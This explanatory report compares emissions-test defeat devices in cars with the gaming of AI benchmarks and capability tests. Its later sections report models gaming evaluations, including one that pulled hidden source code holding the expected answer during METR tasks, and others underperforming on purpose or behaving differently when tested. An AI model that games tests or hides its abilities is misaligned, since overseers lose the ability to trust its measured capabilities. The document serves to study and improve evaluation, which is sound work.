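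The EU also applies the road test after approval. According to *Commission tables proposal on car emissions testing in real driving conditions*, authorities must check cars in circulation every year, and independent parties can carry out officially recognized tests. These checks cover a car for up to five years or 100,000 km. If a maker designed its cars to pass only on a mild day and a familiar route, they would risk failing a later test on a hilly road at 1 °C.

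### Driving outside the test's limits

The RDE test covers a much wider range of conditions than the NEDC, but the limits of that range are also public. The 90 passes came from tests within those limits, so they are not evidence of how clean the cars are at −12 °C, at 1,800 metres or under very hard acceleration.

Under the 2023 regulation, driving outside the extended range of temperature or altitude invalidates a test only if the car exceeds the emission limits. At −12 °C, for example, a pass counts but a failure does not. This saves testers from repeating a successful drive because of a brief cold spell, but it also means that an RDE test cannot enforce the limits in such weather.

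The wider range removes much of the benefit of the thermal windows in older diesels. A car whose emission controls work fully only between 15 and 33 °C could exceed the emissions limit in a valid test at 5 °C. A maker could still reduce the controls just below −7 °C, though far fewer Europeans do most of their driving in such cold. The ban on defeat devices also applies at those temperatures, but the maker might be able to claim an exception for protecting the engine.

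Short trips are a more common weakness of the test. A car emits more while its engine and catalyst are cold, and the 2016 rules left cold-start emissions out of the result. Later rules included them, but defined the cold-start period as no more than the first five minutes, which is less than 6% of a 90-minute test but can be half of a ten-minute drive to work. The separate limit for the urban part gives the cold start more weight, but that part is still much longer than many daily trips.

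Testers also record some emissions, such as carbon monoxide, for which the Euro 6d rules set no road limit.

A car's software might also detect an RDE test. Testers can read signals from the engine computer during the drive, so the software could in principle check for a connected instrument. Detecting the test from the driving alone would be much harder, because any ordinary trip within the test's ranges could be a test.

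### What Euro 7 changes

Euro 7 has applied to new types of cars and vans since 29 November 2026. According to the European Parliament, it will apply to all new cars and vans from 29 November 2027, so makers can generally keep selling models with an older approval until then. It will apply to new types of buses and lorries from 29 May 2028, and to all new ones a year later.

Origo's *Komoly felügyeletet kapnak az új autók, véget érhet az emissziós trükközés* (2026), a Hungarian news report, reports that the main Euro 7 exhaust limits hardly differ from those of the last Euro 6 stage. The laboratory test is stricter about soot, because it now counts particles down to 10 nanometres across instead of 23. Cars also have to stay clean for longer, with the new period set at eight years or 160,000 km, according to To Vima's *EU Euro 7 Emissions Rules Set New Limits for Vehicles*.

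On-board monitoring is the most important change for the gap between test and use. It tracks emissions while the owner drives, whereas older diagnostic systems looked for faulty parts. It can warn the driver about excess emissions and pass the information to garages and authorities through a socket or wirelessly. Origo describes it as a defence against tampering by owners, such as removing the particulate filter or blocking exhaust gas recirculation.

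The same data could show whether a car model as a whole emits more in winter or on short trips, just as fuel meters showed how rarely owners of plug-in hybrids drove on battery power. A maker would then no longer have a small set of drives to prepare for. But the maker designs the car's sensors and software, so authorities will have to compare their readings with independent measurements.

Euro 7 also covers pollution that doesn't come from the exhaust. It limits brake dust to 7 milligrams per kilometre for cars with an engine and 3 for electric cars, which slow down partly by recharging the battery. Limits on tyre wear begin in July 2028. Libnanews' *Euro 7* says that the battery of an electric or plug-in hybrid car must keep 80% of its energy for five years or 100,000 km, and 72% for eight years or 160,000 km. Each requirement needs its own test procedure, and carmakers will know those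 procedures in advance too.

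## Checks by outsiders with roadside sensors and independent road tests

Outsiders can check a car's emissions without the maker's permission. They can buy or rent the same car as any customer, so the maker cannot choose which one they test. They can measure NOx at the tailpipe without access to the car's software and compare the reading with the public legal limit. Researchers, campaign groups, magazines and testing companies have done this across Europe, using either roadside sensors that read the exhaust of passing cars or instruments carried on a single car.

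### Reading exhaust from a passing car

A roadside sensor sends a beam of light through the exhaust plume of each car that drives past. Each gas absorbs particular wavelengths, so the sensor can measure how much of each one the car has added to the surrounding air. *Determination of real-world emissions from passenger vehicles using remote sensing data* (Bernard, Tietge and colleagues, 2018) describes sensors that probe a plume up to 50 times in half a second. Lasers measure the car's speed and acceleration. A camera photographs the number plate, which researchers use to look up the car's make, fuel, engine size and emission standard.

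The sensor can't measure how much exhaust its beam has crossed, because the plume spreads out behind the car. Instead, it measures the ratio of NOx to CO2, which should stay the same as the gases disperse together. Almost all the carbon in the fuel becomes CO2, so this ratio gives the grams of NOx per kilogram of fuel burned.

To compare the result with the legal limit, the researchers also need the car's fuel use per kilometre, which they estimate from the official CO2 value and the known gap between official and real emissions. The Euro 6 diesels in the data had an average official value of 133 grams of CO2 per kilometre, or about 185 after adding 39% for real driving. That corresponds to 58.5 grams of fuel per kilometre. If such a car emits 10 grams of NOx per kilogram of fuel, it emits 585 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, more than seven times the limit of 80.

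One reading says little about a car, because it covers about a second of driving and the driver may have just accelerated hard. Over many readings of the same model, such random differences partly cancel out. If single readings have a standard deviation of σ, the mean of *n* independent readings has a standard error of:

σ / √*n*

If single readings have a standard deviation of 10 grams per kilogram of fuel, the standard error of the mean is 1.8 for 30 readings and 0.5 for 400. Bernard and colleagues reported results only for groups with at least 30 readings.

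Averaging does not remove an error that all the readings share. For example, every car that passes a sensor on a steep hill, as in Zurich, has its engine under heavy load. The researchers therefore checked that the average engine load and temperature for each group were within an ordinary range. Roadside sensors also can't measure idling cars, and they usually miss cold starts and fast motorway driving. But they cost only about €1 per car, and a car's software is unlikely to detect them.

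### What the TRUE initiative found

For The Real Urban Emissions (TRUE) Initiative, Bernard and colleagues analysed a database of more than 700,000 readings taken in five countries between 2011 and 2017. ICCT, the FIA Foundation (a motoring charity) and other groups set up TRUE to give cities independent data. According to ICCT (2025), TRUE began its own measurements in 2017 in London and Paris, covering several hundred thousand vehicles in each city.

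Few individual models had enough readings, so the researchers grouped cars into families by fuel, emission standard, manufacturer group and engine size. About 100 of these families covered 90% of the cars sold in the EU in 2016. Covering the same share with individual model variants would have taken about 1,500 of them.

The readings confirmed that average NOx emissions from diesels had hardly changed between the Euro 1 and Euro 5 standards. Every Euro 5 diesel family emitted at least twice its limit, and the worst emitted 18 times its limit. Among makers of Euro 6 diesels, Jaguar Land Rover did best, at more than twice the limit. All the others emitted more than four times the limit, and Suzuki, Subaru, Fiat Chrysler and Renault-Nissan emitted about 12 times the limit or more. Even the worst makers of Euro 6 petrol cars stayed within 1.5 times the limit. The Euro 6 diesels also emitted significantly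 more below 12 °C, as expected if many had thermal windows.

The car industry called the study "misleading", according to Auto Express' *New “impossible to cheat” emissions rating system launches*. The overall averages are hard to dismiss, because four governments and an environmental group got almost the same averages in road tests with PEMS. The results for single families are less certain. For a 2.2-litre Hyundai-Kia diesel, 80 roadside readings averaged 1.3 grams per kilometre, but 12 Dutch road tests averaged 0.31. Bernard and colleagues suggest that temperature may be the reason, since all the Dutch tests took place between 21 and 25 °C. But the roadside readings also averaged about 22 °C, so temperature may not explain the fourfold difference.

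The method worked better for a Subaru diesel that no government had tested on the road. The researchers estimated from 48 readings that its emissions were 15 times the limit. A German car magazine tested the model with a portable emissions measurement system (PEMS) and found emissions more than 14 times the limit.

Regulators had already used roadside sensors to evaluate inspection programmes, which look for cars that need repair, and EPA published guidance on this in 2004. Bernard and colleagues wrote in 2018 that European authorities had not yet used the sensors to find models that might break the rules. Transport Scotland, a government agency, later worked with TRUE in Edinburgh and Glasgow, where diesels that predated the RDE test still emitted four to eight times their limits on average, despite the software changes that followed the scandal. The first diesels approved under the RDE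 rules emitted about 60% less.

Roadside data also support the Joint Research Centre's conclusion that the RDE test worked. TU Dresden (2025) used readings from across Europe between 2013 and 2023 and found that real-driving tests finally brought diesel NOx into line with the requirements. The newest diesels may emit too little for the sensors to measure reliably. Readings from electric cars, which have no exhaust, can help show the lowest emissions the sensors can reliably detect.

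### Independent road tests

A road test with PEMS covers far fewer cars but measures each one for an hour or more. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German environmental group, and Emissions Analytics, a commercial testing company, have tested diesels this way.

Such tests can give different results for the same model. Bernard, German and colleagues (2019), in *Catching defeat devices*, compared results for the Mercedes C-Class from these two groups, TNO and the German authorities. The results ranged from below the NOx limit to more than 7.5 times the limit, and averaged 2.6 times the limit. The testers had used different engines and procedures, so the disagreement does not mean any of them measured badly. But it leaves room for selective citation, since a carmaker can choose the lowest result and a campaigner the highest.

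A simple change to a laboratory test can be more informative. In 2017 Porsche and Audi faced accusations that their cars used tilt and changes in altitude to choose an emission strategy. The magazine Der Spiegel and experts from TÜV Nord, an inspection company, tilted a car slightly by putting a piece of wood under its stationary wheels during the test, and the car exceeded the NOx limit by 68%. Tilting a car that is tied down on rollers gives the engine almost no extra work, so the engine's needs are unlikely to explain the excess.

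In May 2018 Germany ordered Porsche to recall diesels over emissions cheating. *Verification, Testing, and Runtime Monitoring of Automotive Exhaust Emissions* (Hermanns, Biewer and colleagues, 2018) cites the recall but does not link it to the magazine's test. The West Virginia study is a clearer example of outside testing that led to official action, because CARB followed it up.

### Seven steps to a suspicious calibration

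To prove that a car has a defeat device, a tester must show how the car sensed normal driving and how it then changed its emission controls, according to ICCT's *Defeat device testing in the EU so far not so good*. Bernard and colleagues set out a procedure for doing this without reading the software:

1. Choose a suspicious model, using roadside readings or earlier tests.
2. Confirm that the car has high emissions on the road and passes the official laboratory test.
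3. Fit instruments that measure NOx both before and after the exhaust treatment, if possible without connecting them to the car's computer.
4. Test the car on the road, moving gradually from normal driving towards the conditions of the official test, or the reverse.
5. Test it in the laboratory, moving gradually from official conditions towards normal driving.
6. Compare the results with how the emission controls ought to behave.
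7. Ask the maker to explain what remains.

The road test should come first in step 2, because a laboratory test could put the car into a clean mode that lasts into the next drive. In steps 4 and 5, the tester should ideally change one condition at a time.

The strongest evidence comes from returning the car to test conditions. If emissions rise on a steep hill and fall afterwards, the engine may have been working harder. If emissions stay high until the driver restarts the car, the software is responding to the car's history, which Bernard and colleagues consider a clear sign of a defeat device. If emissions are also high in the official test, the car is probably faulty.

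A hot restart is also a useful check because the catalyst is already warm. In American tests, diesels emitted on average 15% as much NOx after a ten-minute stop as after a cold start. Most European diesels emitted more after a hot restart than after a cold one.

The researchers tried the procedure on two Mercedes C-Class diesels. Both passed the official test with NOx 15% below the limit. In ordinary driving at 2 to 7 °C, one averaged 8.3 times the limit. Emissions reached 20 times the limit on a more realistic city cycle at 0 °C with a warm engine. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices*, a summary of the study, reports that exhaust recirculation and urea treatment became less effective at around 12 °C. Diesel emissions had started to rise at about the same temperature in the roadside data.

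In another test, a driver drove the same lap of a track 14 times. From the tenth lap the car used less urea, although the driving and the NOx leaving the engine stayed about the same. The researchers suspected a timer or a limit on the total amount of urea used, but could not confirm this because a third party cannot compel a maker to answer questions.

ICCT later used a quicker method to check many more cars, comparing their NOx emissions with set thresholds. In government tests under controlled conditions, it found "suspicious" levels in 85% of tests of Euro 5 diesels and 77% of tests of Euro 6 diesels built before the RDE rules. At least 40% of tests showed "extreme" levels, according to FIA Foundation's *True data supports revelation that 13 million vehicles on Europe’s roads are*. In 2025 ICCT estimated that 16 million vehicles had suspicious emissions and 11 million had extreme emissions.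 These figures are weaker evidence than the Mercedes tests, because a car with an undersized catalyst could also exceed a threshold.

### A formal test for "software doping"

Computer scientists call software "doped" if its maker has hidden a function in it that works against the interests of users or society. *Is your software on dope?* (2017) proposed formal definitions of clean software. *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns, 2019) applied one of them to a diesel car. That definition requires that small departures from the official test cause only small changes in emissions.

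Let *v*(*t*) be the car's speed at time *t* in the official test and *N* its NOx emissions per kilometre. In a different drive, the speed is *v*′(*t*) and the emissions are *N*′. In simplified form, the criterion is:

if |*v*′(*t*) − *v*(*t*)| ≤ κᵢ throughout the drive, then |*N*′ − *N*| ≤ κₒ

Here κᵢ is the largest departure in speed that counts as small, and κₒ is the largest acceptable change in emissions. Biewer and colleagues set them at 15 km/h and 180 milligrams per kilometre. They then tested a Nissan van with a Renault diesel engine on a dynamometer:

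| Drive | NOx (mg/km) | Change from the NEDC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEDC | 180 | – | – |
| NEDC with some faster acceleration | 204 | 24 | Pass |
| NEDC with a regular wave of ±5 km/h added to the speed | 584 | 404 | Fail |

The speed stayed within the 15 km/h allowance in both altered drives. In the third drive the van emitted slightly less CO2 than in the NEDC, so it was not burning more fuel.

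This is good reason for suspicion, but not proof. The van emitted 180 milligrams even in the ordinary NEDC, more than twice its legal limit. The researchers attributed this to a lack of calibration and of the optimization that manufacturers do, but under ICCT's procedure a tester would first look for a fault. The wave also made the driver speed up and slow down about every 13 seconds, which can itself raise NOx.

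The criterion would easily have caught Volkswagen's software. Hermanns and colleagues found that a 2013 Volkswagen Sharan would leave its test mode within three minutes if someone drove the NEDC 5 km/h too slowly. A car with a narrow thermal window, meaning that its emissions controls work fully only within a small temperature range, could fail too. This version counts only changes in speed as departures from the test, so repeating the NEDC at 5 °C should give nearly the same result as at 23 °C. But a car that passes may still not be clean, because testers can try only a few of the possible drives. Someone also has to choose the two allowances, and Biewer and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could publish them or regulators could set them.

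Cheap equipment could let owners make similar comparisons. Hermanns and colleagues built a monitor for about $100, compared with about $250,000 for a portable emissions measurement system (PEMS). They used it on an Audi A7, a model known to inject less urea when its urea tank was nearly empty. The car emitted 68 milligrams of NOx per kilometre with a full tank and 187 with a nearly empty one. But the monitor reads the car's own NOx sensor, so it works only if the maker has fitted one that reports accurately.

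### What European rules allow outsiders to do

European law now gives some outside testers a formal role in the yearly checks on cars already in use (in-service conformity checks) and lets them request documents on a car's emission strategies. Market surveillance covers cars regardless of which country approved them.

A campaign group can test a car outside the RDE conditions, and although a high result would not be an official failure, it may persuade an authority to investigate. According to Bernard and colleagues, authorities and technical services gained access to vehicle software from September 2020, but other testers still have to infer from the exhaust what the software does.

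If an authority does nothing, an environmental group may be able to take it to court. Deutsche Umwelthilfe brought C-873/19, the case about the thermal window in Volkswagen's repair, after the German authority approved the new software. The Court of Justice held that such groups must be able to challenge an approval that may break the ban on defeat devices.

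## How developers can raise or lower the result of an AI capability test

Outsiders can test any car they can rent, but AI developers often choose which version of a model to submit. Developers or testers also decide what tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets and what counts as success. The effects of these choices are best documented for ordinary benchmarks, which are public tests of general ability on which developers want a high score.

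### The Llama 4 version that Meta did not release

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models. One of them, Maverick, quickly reached second place on LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena. Visitors to this website enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents. On the usual scale, a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests.

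According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta's Maverick scored 1417, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the public could not download the version that earned this score. Meta said in its launch text that the score came from "an experimental chat version", which it described in its documentation as "optimized for conversationality".

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When LMArena corrected for length and formatting, that version fell from second place to fifth. The version Meta had released ranked 32nd a week after the launch. Neighbouring models' scores often differed only marginally, so the 30-place gap between the two versions exaggerates their difference in quality.

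A Meta spokesperson said the company experimented with "all types of custom variants" and that the customized model it submitted "also performs well on LMArena". Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained the models on test questions. He blamed their uneven quality on services that had not yet set them up properly. LMArena's rules did not explicitly forbid what Meta had done, but the site said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized.

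Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a harsher account as he was leaving the company. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he told the Financial Times that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He was a senior insider, but he had said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama.

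Meta partly disclosed the substitution by mentioning the experimental version at launch, but it used that version's score to promote a model that performed worse. The episode resembles the carmakers' practice of testing one light car for a whole family of heavier ones. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, calls Meta's substitution a defeat device because questions from LMArena went to a different model from the one released to the public. However, his definition requires the switch to be concealed, and Meta's note makes it doubtful that this one was. The substitution also didn't require any software to recognize a test.

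### Picking the best of many variants

Meta had also tested many other versions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 unreleased Meta models on the main leaderboard in March 2025, and ten from Google between January and March. The site hid the models' names, and developers did not have to publish the scores of the versions they dropped.

Choosing the best score gives a developer an advantage even if all its variants are equally good. Each score rests on a limited number of votes, so it is partly luck. If the scores of *N* equally good variants scatter around their true value with a standard deviation of σ, the highest will on average be too high by:

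*c* × σ

If a developer submits several equally good variants of a model and reports only the best score, that score will overstate the model's ability. If scores are normally distributed, the overstatement averages about 1.5 standard deviations for ten variants, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With a standard deviation of 10 points, submitting 27 variants would therefore inflate the result by about 20 points.

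Singh and colleagues tried this on the site. They submitted two identical copies of a small model from Cohere, the AI company where several of them worked. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The margins of error were around 20 points or more in each direction and overlapped in both pairs, so these trials are weak evidence of how large the advantage usually is. The researchers' simulation doesn't settle this either, because their summary gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, but their main text gives about 50 points for 20.

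The site's operators, who now call it Arena, disputed much of the study. They said the simulated gain depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. They put the real advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new users voted. That would fit the formula above if σ were about 5 points, which is plausible with so many votes. The operators also said their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for.

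Arena is right that fresh votes remove the luck, but real differences between variants remain. If voters prefer one variant's chatty style, its score will stay high even if it is no better at writing code or summarizing a contract. Arena thinks it is good that the site helps developers find their best models. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, was disappointed by Arena's first reply to the study and objected that developers who can withhold their other scores have an incentive to game the ranking.

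Singh and colleagues also found that a model could learn what LMArena rewards. When they raised the share of LMArena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. Arena answered that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not carry over to a site with human voters. Cohere competes with the companies criticized in the study. The researchers partly disclosed this stake by listing the models they had submitted themselves.

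LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) limits the ranking to models that the public can use, which would have excluded Meta's experimental version. If a model's votes were cast before its release, LMArena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers may still test several variants privately. LMArena shares those results only with the developer, although Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score.

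### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of AI benchmarks, published two very different scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Both were for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and goal by playing, and it scores higher if it needs few actions compared with people.

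The two scores came from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each state of the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts:

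| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better in the second harness with no reasoning effort than in the first with maximum effort. The best result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other summarizes earlier messages instead of deleting them.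 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

Neither of Astra's scores is evidence of cheating. The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter harness measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize labels the results accordingly.

News reports misled readers when they dropped the harness labels. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

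### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A score can also depend on how the tester treats runs in which the model broke the rules. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. It tests the model on software tasks that take skilled people from a few minutes to a day.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on these tasks, which for METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In June 2026 METR (2026) published three estimates from the same test:

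| How METR treated runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR compared three ways of scoring runs in which the model took a shortcut, and did not consider any of the results a robust measure of the model's ability. Counting such a run as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might also have been able to solve the task properly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding these runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

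METR chose the scoring rules and published all three estimates, so the spread isn't evidence that OpenAI manipulated the result. Other models broke rules too. In cyber tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the five models listed by The Decoder did so in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. METR believes that these rates vary with the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, which would give the tester some influence over them too.

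METR concluded that Sol had not reached "Critical", OpenAI's threshold for dangerous self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. METR's post drew on confidential information, so OpenAI had to approve it before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

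### How a test can miss a dangerous ability

A developer that wants a low score on a dangerous-capability test can make the same kinds of choices in the opposite direction:

- It can give the model weak tools, or a harness that discards what the model has learned.
- It can allow few attempts or stop each one early.
- It can count a refusal as inability, although someone may later find a way around the refusal.
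- It can test an early version and then train the model further before release.
- It can set success criteria that a capable model may easily miss, such as a rigid answer format.

A strict answer format can considerably lower a model's score. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, at first rejected multiple-choice answers from Llama 4 in the form "The best answer is A". When the company began accepting them, its overall index score for Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model, rose from 36 to 43, while Maverick's rose only from 49 to 50, according to The Decoder.

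Refusals are harder to handle, because a developer can reasonably want to know how its product will behave with safeguards on, but that is a different question from what the model can do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, points out that if a developer reports results only for a model with safeguards, the model may look less dangerous than it will be once users find ways around them. OpenAI avoided some of these problems with Sol by giving METR both the final version and a "railfree" one, apparently without the usual safeguards.

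Developers can also make most of these choices for innocent reasons. Tools take time to build, long runs cost money, and a developer may have only an early version ready when testing has to begin. A weak test therefore doesn't reveal why the developer ran it that way.

### Ten attempts and a 20% threshold

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards if its model can complete a certain cyberattack at least 20% of the time. The model succeeds in 5% of single attempts. If the developer allows one attempt, it reports 5%, well below the threshold. If it allows ten independent attempts and counts at least one success as a pass, the same model scores 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, which is twice the threshold. Four attempts would give 18.5% and five would give 22.6%, so a single extra attempt can decide whether the developer has to act. If the promise does not state the number of attempts, the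 developer can choose either result without breaking the promise.

The calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. Real attempts may be less independent. For example, if the model always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the rest, its result stays at 5% no matter how many times the tester repeats them.

The right number of attempts to allow in a test depends on the threat. An attacker who can see whether an exploit worked may keep trying, so ten attempts or many more would be realistic. A person following faulty laboratory instructions may not notice the mistake for weeks and may have materials for only one try. Testers should choose the number for each threat before they see the results.

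### What larger test budgets have revealed

AISI measured how much a low limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes as it works, can reduce a model's test score. In its set of narrow cyber tasks, success rose steadily as the limit increased. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. A tester who set the limit below 10 million would have recorded all of these as failures. On software engineering tasks, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

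Newer models gained more from larger token budgets than older ones, so a limit that was adequate for last year's model may hide more of what this year's model can do. The Decoder also reports that the number of tokens a model needs follows a power law in the time a human expert would take, which means that doubling the human time always multiplies the tokens by the same factor. A fixed budget is therefore most likely to cut off the longest tasks, which may matter most for judging whether a model could carry out a serious attack.

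More computation does not raise scores on every test. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, all the models stopped improving within the standard budget. According to AISI, this is because a larger budget helps most when the model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an exploit. The budget therefore affects tests of dangerous cyberattack capabilities more than tests that only ask for medical advice.

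AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it estimates their time horizons in cyber tasks. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the limit keeps results comparable between models, and that without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. AISI has no product to sell, so a token limit that lowers scores is not in itself a sign of bad faith. But AISI discloses its limit, so readers can take it into account.

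Testers with a commercial interest will also be tempted to set low limits to save money. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A developer can fairly answer that attackers also have limited money, but that is a reason to choose a budget that a capable attacker could afford, not the cheapest one that produces a score.

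Tools and prompts can make as much difference as the budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a review of how academic papers describe AI abilities, cites 2024 work by METR which found that, on certain tasks where a model acts on its own, differences in elicitation changed the results much more than moving from one version of a model to another. A new model that its developer tests with a poor set-up could therefore appear weaker than its predecessor did with a good one.

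### What evaluation reports leave out

Readers could allow for these choices if developers described them, but reports often omit the necessary details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that readers may be unable to tell whether a low score comes from the model's limits, weak elicitation or a failure to test the safeguards hard enough. *Frontier Lag* argues that a claim about a model's ability applies only to a test configuration if it omits how the testers elicited that ability. The paper describes such incomplete claims as typical of the research literature.

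Several groups have proposed standard forms for reporting test results. *EvalCards* (2025) asks developers to name the benchmark for each ability they test and to give the score, metric and prompting set-up. Another researcher could then repeat the test under the same conditions. In the cyberattack example above, the form should make clear whether the 5% score is based on one attempt or ten.

A developer can fully disclose how it ran a test and still have run a weak one. For example, it could report accurately that it allowed one attempt, gave the model no tools and counted every refusal as a failure. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that combines published results from many sources, scores how completely developers document their tests. The paper warns that developers may present a high completeness score as evidence of a good evaluation, although the score does not measure quality.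 Even if American truck engine makers had fully disclosed their fuel-saving software, EPA would still have had to judge whether it was acceptable.

### Whether any developer has understated a model on purpose

No frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models) is publicly known to have deliberately understated a model's dangerous abilities in a capability test. In the Maverick case, the score was too high for the released model. Ferrara lists cases of models performing below their measured ability, but these come from research demonstrations, not from developers preparing a release.

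Companies in other industries have programmed products to behave differently in tests. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) mentions smartphones that speed up during common benchmarks, and HP printers that began rejecting other companies' ink cartridges months after a software update. These examples make it conceivable that an AI developer would deliberately understate a model's capabilities, but they are not evidence that this has happened. Researchers have also shown in experiments that some AI models can underperform on capability tests, which is a separate matter from whether a developer arranges a low score.

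The lack of a known case is weak reassurance. Volkswagen sold cars with test-recognition software for years before anyone outside the company could prove it, and investigators eventually found the code. A developer that tries less hard on a capability test leaves no comparable evidence. Outsiders can test the released model, but often only with its safeguards on, and they may not know what tools the developer had. They would probably need internal messages or a witness to prove intent.

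A developer can also understate a model's abilities unintentionally. OpenAI was puzzled by Sol's low score on the puzzle games, so its staff read the model's attempts and found two settings that had lowered the score. They had a clear reason to look, because the score made their product seem worse than it was. A low score on a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons is welcome, so a busy team may accept it without reading the attempts.

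## Where the comparison between cars and AI models holds and where it fails

AI researchers have borrowed from the Volkswagen case in several ways. *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) calls the cheating "inverse" algorithmic regulation, because the company covertly used an algorithm to influence how regulators measured its cars. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (Biewer, Baum and colleagues, 2023) adapts a test for diesel software to AI systems that evaluate people. In its hypothetical example, a university uses software to score applicants for a doctoral programme. If two applicants differ by a distance *d*, their scores may differ by at most *f*(*d*), where *f* is a function fixed in advance. A monitor warns the staff member overseeing the scores when a small difference between applicants produces a large difference in the result.

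Two more recent papers compare the AI model itself to the cheating car. One defines an AI defeat device, and the other works out what a test can still prove when the system recognizes the test.

### Ferrara's three conditions

According to Ferrara, a model has a defeat device if:

- some property of its input occurs at a different rate in tests than in ordinary use;
- the model behaves differently when that property is present, and neither the model nor its operator has declared this; and
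- the model does better on the test's stated criterion, φ, in tests than in use.

He writes the last condition as a difference between two averages, which has to reach some positive amount Δ:

E_test[φ] − E_use[φ] ≥ Δ > 0

A test's stated criterion may differ from its purpose. A dangerous-capability test is meant to measure ability accurately, but its stated criterion may be a score low enough for release. A model that deliberately fails meets that criterion while hiding the ability the test was meant to measure.

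Ferrara leaves intent out of the definition, so it covers both behaviour that an engineer installed and behaviour that emerged in training. He sorted 30 published cases, of which 12 raise the model's result, 12 lower it and six change its behaviour in some other way. He included only cases that fit the definition, so these numbers don't show how common each kind is.

He describes a car's defeat device as a component that detects the test, which is narrower than the American and EU definitions. His three formal conditions are broader than that description. An undisclosed thermal window would meet them because temperature differs between the laboratory and the road, and nobody would have to prove the purpose that the English High Court requires. The window would be treated similarly under the EU Court's reading. But a maker could avoid his definition by declaring the window, whereas a declared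 device can still be illegal under American and EU law.

### Contaminated benchmarks and weak elicitation

The three conditions give different results for different ways of getting a misleading score:

| Case | Signal that separates test from use | Concealed change | Favourable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's software | Distance driven over time | Cleaner engine settings | Yes |
| Undisclosed thermal window | Temperature | Full emission controls only in mild air | Yes |
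| Benchmark contamination | Questions the model saw in training | Better answers to those questions | Yes |
| Weak elicitation | None | None | Often |

Benchmark contamination happens when test questions end up in a model's training data. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of the questions it has seen and 60% of similar new ones. If users mostly ask new questions, the benchmark overstates the model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points.

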